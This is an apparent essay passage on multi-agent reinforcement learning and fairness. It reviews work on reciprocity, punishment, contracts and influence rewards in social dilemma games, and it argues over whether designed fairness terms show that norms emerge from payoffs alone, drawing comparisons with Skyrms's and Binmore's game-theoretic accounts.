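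The agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner deviates from that policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without the deviating action. The difference in the partner's payoff is the partner's gain from cheating. The agent adds up these gains, and once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then returns to cooperating.

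The table gives the results in Coins. The third column shows how much worse the strategy does against a defector than another defector would, and the last column shows how much a partner gains by cooperating with the strategy instead of defecting.

| Strategy | Payoff against itself | Loss to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
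| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat with learned policies | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Two tit-for-tat agents earn nearly as much together as two pure cooperators, and tit-for-tat is the only one of the three strategies that makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish partner. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against each strategy, the learner exploited the pure cooperator but learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent. This is an advantage over the guilty agents in Cleanup, which would keep working for a free rider.

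However, the designer has written the reciprocity into the agent, and Foerster and colleagues object that cooperation does not emerge from the learning rule. The agent also needs a simulator of the game and knowledge of its partner's payoffs. Above all, someone has to define what counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as maximizing the joint payoff, or total welfare. They say that this choice suits symmetric games and that a designer could use Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse utility instead. A fairness term would then return as the standard by which the agent judges its partner.

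They also assume that all cooperative policies divide the total in the same way, and they leave how to split the gains to others. The assumption is reasonable in Coins, where each player can collect its own color. It fails in Cleanup, where the largest total requires some agents to clean while others eat, and the joint payoff does not determine who does which.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, designed a kind of reciprocity for Cleanup and Harvest with five players. One agent, the innovator, learns only from its own material payoff. The other four are imitators, which also receive an intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator:

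intrinsic reward = −(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

N measures the niceness of an agent's recent conduct. In one version, the researchers define it by hand, as a decaying count of the waste an agent has removed in Cleanup, and in Harvest by how many other apples were growing near each apple the agent picked. In the other version, a network learns to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected return. In Coins, the network's average score was −0.35 when the innovator took the imitator's coins and about zero when it took its own.

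Selfish behavior lowered the innovator's own return because the four imitators soon copied it. In Cleanup, the innovator occasionally went to the river and the imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents picked their apples on average a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas picking at an even rate would put the average at halfway. Groups with imitators also began to deplete the orchard early in training, but then recovered and ended with a higher collective return. When several copies of a trained Cleanup innovator kept learning together without imitators, cleaning and returns quickly fell.

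The imitators' added reward compares what agents do, unlike inequity aversion and social value orientation. An imitator that stays among the apples while the innovator cleans loses reward even if both end up with the same number of apples. The division of work in Cleanup stayed reasonably equal, as one would expect. This is close to the idea of fairness as reciprocity, but the designer has built it in directly. The designer also decides who leads and who follows, gives the imitators access to the innovator's observations and actions in the learned version, and tunes the strength of the reward for each game. The learned version does not work where agents have different payoffs or abilities, because a network trained on the innovator's conduct scores the imitator's.

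Eccles and colleagues describe the learned measure of niceness as a social norm that the imitators share, but each imitator applies it only to itself and the innovator. No imitator expects anything of the others or penalizes them for falling short, so the group cooperates with the innovator as its leader.

### Learning to punish

A norm needs enforcement, and agents need a reason to enforce it when punishing others lowers their own reward. The envious agents in Harvest gave up reward for every fine they imposed because they disliked earning less than others. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) used agents without this dislike, in a game that rewarded them for punishing.

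Eight agents at a time forage among 24 types of berries, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. The delay is so long that a learner can hardly connect the harm with the berry. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some groups, the game has a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that breaks the rule is marked with a different color that the others can see, and whoever hits a marked agent gets 35 points back, for a net gain of 15.

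Without a rule against eating a poisonous berry, groups of agents never learned to avoid it. With the rule, agents first became good at punishing those marked for eating the berry, and then stopped eating it themselves. Some groups also had a pointless taboo on a harmless berry. These groups ate less poison throughout training than groups with the useful rule alone. They also had a significantly higher collective return in the third and fourth of ten training stages, but this advantage was gone by the end. Köster and colleagues think the extra taboo helped by giving agents more practice in punishing and complying.

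The payoffs explain why the agents obey even the pointless rule. The forbidden berry is worth 4 points and an agent that is hit loses 35, so, ignoring the time spent eating, the berry is worth eating only if the chance of being hit is below about 11%. The game itself supplies the rule, the mark that identifies offenders and the reward for punishing them. The agents therefore learned to enforce and obey a norm that the researchers had written, which Köster and colleagues list as a clear limitation. The experiment also provides little evidence about cooperation in a social dilemma, because the poison mostly harms whoever eats it, so agents that obey the useful rule aren't making a sacrifice for the group.

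In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn the content of the norm as well. Every agent can see a public record of who could have punished whom, in what circumstances, and whether they did. Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given agent. The agent gets an intrinsic reward for punishing someone its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anyone else. It also learns from its own material payoff, so it has a reason to avoid provoking punishment.

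One of the two games is a version of Harvest with red, green and blue berries. Agents can replant berries in another color, and each color grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone benefits if the group picks one. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents disagree about the color because half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning one of them.

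Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the classifier were better than plain learners at settling on one color or one kind of pollution, and they earned more. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain came from whom they punished. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues also measured how likely agents were to be hit after planting the dominant color, planting another color or not planting at all. Agents that deviated from the group's choice were more likely to be hit.

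This meets the definition of a norm, because agents predict what the group will punish and then enforce it. The norm can still be a bad one, because agents amplify whatever pattern of punishment happens to arise early in training. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody prefers. An equality score would favor blue, because everyone earns the same in an all-blue field, while half of the agents in an all-red field earn twice as much per berry as the rest. But nobody earns more per berry in an all-blue field than in an all-red or all-green one.

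The designer supplies the agents' motive to punish along with the group and the beam they punish with. The game also colors each agent according to its latest work, which makes free riders easy to spot. The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise the collective return rose early and then fell. The public record mattered less, since groups in which each agent learned only from the punishments it saw still did better than plain learners, though not as well as groups with the full record. Vinitsky and colleagues consider public sanctions a milder assumption than public rewards, which inequity aversion and social value orientation normally need. A human driver, for example, can honk at a self-driving car but cannot broadcast how much reward they are getting.

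*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) uses no punishment. Its agents infer a group's rules by watching experienced members, and they maintain those rules as members come and go. But the agents are designed to comply with the norms they infer, and the paper leaves open what would motivate them to do so. Learning what a norm requires is a separate problem from having a reason to follow it. Here, as in the work of Vinitsky and colleagues, the designers solved part of the second problem in advance.

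### Payments and contracts

Agents can also reward each other for cooperating. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), an agent learns a function that maps its own observation and the others' actions to a reward for each other agent. It adjusts this function to raise its own material payoff, accounting for how the rewards will change what the others learn. Like LOLA, the method therefore requires the agent to know or estimate the others' parameters and learning steps. The game must also let one agent add a reward directly to another's learning process.

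In our earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that A is selfish and that only A can promise a payment, which comes out of A's own payoff. If A cooperates, B gains 2 by defecting, so A would have to pay more than 2 and would keep less than 1. If A defects, B loses only 1 by cooperating, so a payment of 1.1 is enough, and A keeps 3.9. A therefore pays B to cooperate while defecting itself. Both are better off than under mutual defection, but A gets nearly all of the gain. If both players can promise payments, the result can be more even. When each promises the other 2.1 for cooperating, cooperation is the better choice for both, the payments cancel out, and each ends up with 3.

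A contract goes further by binding the parties to their agreement. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added formal contracts to Markov games. They prove that if the agents observe the whole state of the game and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would want to depart at any point in the game. They also trained deep reinforcement learning agents with contracts in several social dilemmas. Learning to use contracts proved difficult in practice, so they developed a training method, MOCA, that led to high total payoffs. The theorem does not cover Cleanup and Harvest as described earlier, where each agent sees only the squares around it.

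Agents with contracts can remain entirely selfish, but they need someone or something to enforce the agreement. In a simulation, the program does this perfectly and for free. The theorem also concerns the total, which the parties can divide in very different ways. The table applies this to the same prisoner's dilemma:

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement, both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
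| A defects and pays B 1.1 to cooperate | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Contract: both cooperate, no payment | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Contract: both cooperate, B pays A 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6 |

Both contracts are socially optimal. If A can make a single offer that B must accept or refuse, a selfish A proposes the last one and a selfish B signs it, since 1.1 is better than 1. This is the ultimatum game again, over the 4 extra points that cooperation creates. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, B would refuse if its envy weight were above 0.03, because accepting would gain it only 0.1 points and leave it 3.8 behind A. Contracts can therefore get selfish agents to cooperate, but a fair split depends on who makes the offer or on the parties' attitudes to inequality.

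### Rewarding influence over others

The agents in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* receive an intrinsic reward for influencing what other agents do. At each step, an agent considers the actions it could have taken instead and predicts how the others would have responded. Its reward grows with how much its actual choice changes their behavior compared with these alternatives. Each agent can learn its own model of the others to make these predictions.

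In this 2018 work, agents rewarded for influencing others earned a higher collective reward in sequential social dilemmas than strong baselines, which often failed to learn at all. In another experiment, the influence reward trained agents to use a communication channel. The designer must build in this reward, and the agent needs either access to the others' policies or a good model of them.

The influence reward improves coordination and, in these games, increases cooperation. It does not depend on who ends up with the apples or on whether the influence benefits anyone. If an agent's movements reliably determine whether another agent goes to the river, the first agent earns the same influence reward for leading the other there and cleaning alongside it as for sending it there alone and eating the apples.

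## Discovery or assumption: the argument and its objections

Groups of agents with inequity aversion or a social value orientation have kept rivers clean and orchards alive. Someone could conclude that fairness norms arise whenever agents pursue their payoffs for long enough. The argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. Without a fairness term, the agents in these experiments do not cooperate.
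2. The fairness term changes what the agents pursue.
3. The designer chose the term because it stands for fairness or because it produces cooperation.
4. An experiment does not discover what its designer put into it.

If all four hold, the experiments do not show that norms come from payoffs alone. Critics have raised parts of this argument against these agents. Other parts come from reward-shaping theory and a philosophical debate about evolutionary models, and they apply here only by analogy.

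### What failure without the term shows

Not all learners need a fairness term to cooperate, since agents also cooperate when their partners reciprocate, when they gain from punishing others, or when contracts bind them. But the argument depends only on the plain learners in these experiments, which failed to cooperate without one.

The plain learners are the control group in this comparison, so the more completely they fail, the stronger the evidence that the payoffs alone were not enough and that the added reward term made the difference.

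Still, agents may fail to learn cooperation even when their payoffs can support it. In the game of Chicken, as Hughes and colleagues note, the stable outcomes are those in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Cleanup seems to have the same structure, with greed but no fear. If so, a group in which two agents clean and three eat could be stable with apples as the only reward, because a cleaner that stopped would also have fewer apples to eat. Plain learners that end with nothing would then have missed a stable outcome. They learn by trial and error, and an agent's first trip to clean the river earns it no reward.

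### A new goal or an aid to learning

The fairness term may therefore only help agents find what was already in their interest. Designers often add shaping rewards for that purpose, but these can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a program extra rewards while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe for a single agent. The designer assigns every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

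F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That total is the same whatever the agent does in between, so the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues proved that an addition of any other form may lead to policies that are poor by the original reward, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

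With several agents, the corresponding question is whether the additions change the Nash equilibria, the sets of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based additions leave the equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved that an addition without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

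Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the difference with two learners. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they pick different ones. The researchers trained pairs with several kinds of extra reward:

| Extra reward | What the pairs learned |
| --- | --- |
| None | the best outcome, 72% of the time |
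| Potential-based, favoring matching actions | the best outcome every time |
| Potential-based, favoring mismatched actions | the safe route |
| Not potential-based, favoring mismatched actions | mismatched actions |

The last kind gave agents 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for mismatching. A mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents learned to mismatch, which the original game penalized. The potential-based bonus for mismatching could not have this effect, because the agents lost it again when they left that state.

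We applied the test for a potential-based addition to the inequity-aversion term ourselves, and the term fails it. Suppose all agents start an episode with smoothed rewards of zero. If they earn the same at every moment, the term adds nothing. If one of them pulls ahead, the term reduces that agent's reward. A potential-based term would have added the same discounted total in both cases. The target-angle penalty of social value orientation fails for the same reason, since it is zero for an agent that stays on target all episode but not for one that strays.

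A failed test shows only that the term changes the equilibria in some games. The Dictate game is one of them. A selfish agent has no reason to press the button there, and no potential-based bonus could make pressing the better policy, yet guilty agents pressed. Hughes and colleagues also write that inequity aversion "alters the effective payoffs from cooperation and defection", which is consistent with the claim that the term changes what agents pursue.

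The experiment with delayed penalties indicated that the term also speeds up learning. The two effects can be separated. With the figures used earlier (a guilt weight of 0.05, a decay factor of 0.975 and a discount factor of 0.99), the effective weight on guilt is about 1.4, so an agent is better off leaving an apple that would put it ahead of everyone else.

If the designer instead sets the potential to minus the agent's average lead over the others, taking the same apple brings an immediate penalty of 0.99, nearly the apple's full value. As the lead fades, the agent gets small rewards that start at 0.035 per step and also add up to 0.99 after discounting. The agent is therefore penalized as soon as it pulls ahead but has no new long-run reason to refuse the apple.

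Hughes and colleagues did not train agents in this way. If such agents kept the river clean, the apples alone would be enough to sustain their cooperation, and the warning would only have helped them find it. If they failed while guilty agents succeeded, the cooperation would depend on the changed goal. The goals of the agents in the actual experiments did change, but nobody knows how much of their cooperation depends on that.

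### Why the designers chose these terms

The third premise gives two reasons for choosing a fairness term, that it stands for fairness or that it yields cooperation. Hughes and colleagues give a different one. They wanted to understand which "inductive biases" (built-in tendencies that make a learner favor some solutions over others) in individuals lead human groups to cooperate, and to build agents with the same biases, hoping they would handle complex group tasks in a human-like way. They chose inequity aversion because economists had studied it extensively in people. McKee and colleagues took social value orientation from social psychology for similar reasons, and suggest that psychologists could use the agents as a modeling tool.

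Why a designer chose a reward term affects what the experiments can test. If the designer tries out terms until one makes agents cooperate, the cooperation is no surprise. A term that comes from experiments on people could have failed, and in two of the four main cases it did little or nothing: guilt hardly helped in Harvest, and envy did not help in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues report this and call the success "task-conditional". So the experiments tested the form of the term, but not its weights, because the researchers chose those with a sweep.

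Given this aim, it is no defect that the designers supplied the preference. An experimenter who wants to know what a drug does has to administer the drug. The experiments show what can follow if individuals have a certain bias, and leave open where the bias came from. Hughes and colleagues say as much, writing that "it remains to be seen" whether evolving agents would acquire inequity aversion. (When Wang and colleagues tried evolution, the rewards that survived did not seem to compare agents at all.)

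Wang and colleagues criticize these agents directly. They describe the inequity-aversion reward as "hand-crafted", and say the same of opponent modeling and planning with perfect knowledge of the rules, two approaches to cooperation that use no fairness term. Their objection is mainly about engineering. They think systems that learn more for themselves generalize better, and that a designer can't anticipate the right balance between individual and group reward for every game. They do not accuse Hughes and colleagues of presenting an assumption as a discovery.

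Hughes and colleagues hold another design, the joint reward, to a standard of this kind. Besides their objection that it assumes altruism, they have some practical ones:

- Agents receive rewards that they did nothing to earn, which confuses learning, and this gets worse as the group grows.
- In realistic settings the group's total may be private.
- Agents that learn from the total adapt too closely to their particular partners.

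The privacy objection applies equally to their own agents, which observe every other agent's smoothed reward and could add these rewards up.

It is harder to argue that inequity aversion assumes altruism than that a joint reward does. An agent that maximizes the group's total has no private interest, so it faces no dilemma. An agent that feels guilt still receives the full value of every apple it eats, and it can exploit others or be exploited. But the difference is one of degree. If a joint reward assumes altruism, then guilt with an effective weight above 1 assumes something close to a preference for equality.

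### What the designers did not write

The last premise, that an experiment does not discover what its designer put into it, is too strong as it stands. Every theorem follows from its axioms, and mathematicians still discover theorems. A defender of the experiments can reply that the reward terms do not mention cleaners, police or distances between harvesters, yet the agents learned all of these. How good this reply is depends on how much the agents had to add in each case:

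| Behavior | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilty agents give apples away in the Dictate game | a penalty for being ahead and a button that ends the lead | to press the button |
| An envious agent fines others in Harvest | a penalty for being behind and a beam that costs its target 50 points | whom to hit, and when |
| The other four agents spare the orchard | the fines | which behavior avoids them |
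| Two agents clean the river while three eat | a penalty for being ahead and a river that feeds the apples | that cleaning feeds the others, and who should do it |
| Agents with high target angles keep their distance | a target split of payoffs | that crowded patches die |

In the Dictate game, the behavior follows almost directly from the penalty. Keeping one's distance is a much less direct result, because a preferred split of payoffs doesn't specify where an agent should stand.

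Policing falls somewhere between discovery and assumption. An envious agent will obviously use a punishment beam if firing it sacrifices little reward, but firing at random would not save an orchard. In their theory, Hughes and colleagues have to assume that the enforcer hits defectors more than cooperators. They suggest this might happen because the behavior that keeps an agent out of the enforcer's way may also be cooperative, and because enforcers may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation. The envy term guarantees neither, so the training runs showed something that Hughes and colleagues could not derive from the formula.

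The four agents without envy in that orchard learned restraint even though their reward contains no concern for others, which makes their behavior the best candidate for a discovery. However, they learned it from fines imposed by an agent with the designed preference. Their restraint is evidence that selfish agents respond to deterrence, but it doesn't show where the motive to deter comes from.

It is also unclear whether any of these behaviors is a norm. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, defines norms as conventions backed by sanctions, which may be laws or just social pressure. No one has shown that sanctions back the spacing convention in HarvestPatch. Harvest does have sanctions, but a single agent may impose all of them, and it does so because others are richer. The experiment does not show that the other four agents expect restraint from one another.

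A designer can use potential-based shaping to contribute something other than a goal or a behavior. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this shaping has the same effect as giving the learner initial beliefs about how good each state is. In their experiment, agents always reached the best outcome with good initial beliefs and never with bad ones. The game's own payoffs made that outcome stable, but they did not produce it alone, because the designer's shaping determined whether the agents reached it.

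### Two meanings of "payoff"

The argument's conclusion is about "payoffs alone". "Payoff" can mean material gain, such as money or apples, or it can mean utility, a number that already includes everything a player cares about. Game theorists commonly use it in the second sense.

Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses these payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
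| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

He gets this game from an easier one, in which mutual cooperation is already stable, by supposing that defecting against a cooperator brings a higher reward than cooperating. He considers each game a reasonable model of some real interactions.

The change can also go the other way. Suppose a player feels guilt with a weight of 0.5. Exploiting a cooperator puts the player 3 points ahead, so the payoff of 4 becomes 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is now stable. But a law that fines exploiters 1.5 points would produce the same table for a player who feels no guilt. Nobody could tell from the table whether the player's concerns or circumstances had changed.

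The claim that inequity-averse agents' cooperation arises from payoffs alone is true but trivial if payoffs are utilities, because the agents' dislike of being ahead is part of the payoff they act on. If payoffs are material, the claim would be an important finding, but these experiments don't support it. It is a mistake to establish the claim in the first sense and then report it in the second, and the mistake is easy to make with learning agents because they all maximize a reward.

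The same ambiguity applies to the problem the agents solved. Cleanup remains a social dilemma throughout if payoffs are counted in apples, but a group of sufficiently guilty agents may not face one in terms of subjective reward. McKee and colleagues separate the two kinds of payoff using Kelley and Thibaut's distinction between the given matrix and the effective one. Hughes and colleagues separate them by reporting the group's apples and fines.

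### The game is an assumption too

People design even the material payoffs. Wang and colleagues point out that "real environments don't provide scalar reward signals to learn from". An apple in Cleanup is worth 1 because the designers made it worth 1. Removing the fairness term therefore doesn't give agents a neutral starting point.

Agents are rewarded only for apples, and every apple is worth the same, so an agent with 200 apples has as much reason to take another as an agent with none. People value a tenth apple less than a first. If agents did too, the greediest harvester in an orchard would gain less by stripping it and lose less by giving apples away. An agent might then look somewhat generous without any fairness term in its reward.

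The size of the fine matters even more. Suppose an envious agent in a group of five is behind all the others. It loses 1 point by firing the beam, which widens its gaps to the other four by 4 points in total. A hit narrows one of those gaps by the size of the fine. If the fine is 4 points or less, firing leaves the agent with at least as much envy as before and 1 point fewer, however heavily envy counts in its reward. In Harvest the fine is 50 points, so firing is well worth it. If the beam had taken only 3 points from its target for each point the agent lost, the same agent would have had no reason to police the orchard.

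Hughes and colleagues included the fining beam because punishment that also lowers the punisher's own payoff is critically important in human dilemmas of this kind. Like inequity aversion, this kind of punishment is a feature of human groups that they built into the model. This is reasonable for a model of people, but removing envy from the agents still leaves an assumption about how people enforce cooperation.

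The third design choice is symmetry. All five agents have the same body, the same view and the same reward for an apple, which makes an equal split the obvious compromise. Demir and colleagues showed with unequal games that the original terms can fail badly without this symmetry.

Philosophers have made similar objections to evolutionary game theory, which studies how behavior spreads through a population when successful behavior becomes more common. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, discusses the charge that its games are too arbitrary and too simple to explain interesting social behavior. He thinks the charge can be answered, but only by attending to what fairness and justice are. Ernst was not writing about learning agents, but the charge easily applies to them, because designing a grid world involves many more choices than filling in a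 table of four payoffs. His answer applies too. Showing that Cleanup works with other numbers of apples would not settle whether its outcome is *fair*, which is a real question when two cleaners feed three others.

### The same dispute over Skyrms's models

Skyrms's 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract* is a good comparison because his models contain no preference for fairness. In one of them, two people each demand a share of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Demanding half is one strategy among others, and each strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, a rule known as the replicator dynamics.

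Suppose people can demand a third, a half or two thirds, and meet at random. Our arithmetic gives what each kind of person earns in two different populations:

| Population | Demands ⅓ | Demands ½ | Demands ⅔ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone demands ½ | 0.33 | **0.50** | 0 |
| Half demand ⅓, half demand ⅔ | **0.33** | 0.25 | **0.33** |

In a population where everyone demands half, nobody gains by asking for more or less, so the equal split is stable. But the mixture of modest and greedy people is stable too, since a newcomer who asks for half earns less than anyone else. The mixture is wasteful, because two greedy people who meet get nothing. In Skyrms's simulations, more starting populations ended at the equal split than at the unequal outcomes.

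This is much closer to fairness from material payoffs alone than anything in Cleanup, but it has its own assumptions, including one about who meets whom. If people meet their own type with probability r and otherwise meet someone at random, a rare person who demands half does better than the modest and greedy people when r is above one sixth, so the unequal mixture collapses. If greedy people could instead seek out modest ones, they would earn 0.67 each, more than anyone earns under the equal split. *Models and Reality*, a review of the book by Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), discusses Skyrms's use of such correlated meetings. Wang and colleagues made a similar assumption when they sorted agents by cooperativeness.

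D'Arms (1998) and two co-authors modeled the same bargaining game and found that Skyrms's account holds up under some variations but less well under others. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who wrote the commentary *Games Social Animals Play* (1999) on Skyrms's book, was among those who also doubted how robust such models are. *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* then defended the approach against D'Arms's criticisms with a different model, in which space affects how people divide the dollar.

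Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, argued that the replicator dynamics make sense as a model of people imitating one another, and that bargaining is at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. He also cited evidence that evolutionary models explain human behavior better than rational choice models do.

All of these criticisms are about Skyrms's models, but similar ones apply to the agents. Even when the fairness preference is removed, critics can look for assumptions in the game, the list of possible strategies and the pattern of meetings. Answering them would require varying these choices and reporting how often fairness survives. The experiments with agents cover only a few games, and training a population takes millions of steps, whereas Skyrms could run his model from thousands of starting points.

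The bargaining game is also morally simpler than Cleanup. Neither person earned the dollar or has a better claim to it, so an equal split looks fair on almost any view. In Cleanup, some agents do the work that makes the apples grow. Even a perfect explanation of equal division in Skyrms's game would not carry over to a case where some agents deserve a larger share.

### Explaining fair conduct and justifying it

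Ken Binmore, the economist who criticized Fehr and Schmidt's use of data, has a theory of fairness that also starts from self-interest. He summarizes it in *Kitcher on Natural Morality*, a commentary on Kitcher's later book about the evolution of ethics. His theory relies on the folk theorem for repeated games. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

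In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who meet repeatedly can sustain mutual cooperation at 3 points each per round. They can also sustain an arrangement in which one always cooperates and the other defects in nearly two rounds out of three. The favored player then averages almost 4.33 points and the other just over 1, which is still more than the 1 point from mutual defection. Self-interest supports both arrangements and many between them, so it doesn't determine which one people adopt. According to Binmore, fairness norms evolved among hunter-gatherers as a way of choosing among them.

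On this view, fairness selects among outcomes that self-interest can already sustain, but the inequity-aversion term also changes which outcomes are stable. The potential-based version of guilt described above would be closer to Binmore's idea, since it could guide agents towards an equal outcome only if that outcome was already an equilibrium when agents were rewarded only for apples. Experiments with this version would test his kind of theory better than the existing experiments do.

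Binmore describes his theory as less ambitious than Kitcher's. He wants to explain which fairness norms people have, using game theory as a framework for the anthropological evidence. Whether such an explanation can also justify a norm is a separate question. In the dollar game, the mixture of greedy and modest people is as much a product of evolution as the equal split, so if having evolved were enough to justify an arrangement, it would justify both.

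Envy protected the orchard in Harvest, which gives someone who wants to protect orchards a reason to install envy, but it doesn't make envy a good motive. In Cleanup, guilt led to groups in which two agents did most of the cleaning. The fact that this arrangement is stable, or that agents with a certain reward reliably learn it, doesn't justify making the cleaners work for the others. A justification would have to appeal to something else, such as equal shares, need or the group's total reward, and the designer would have to defend that choice on moral grounds.
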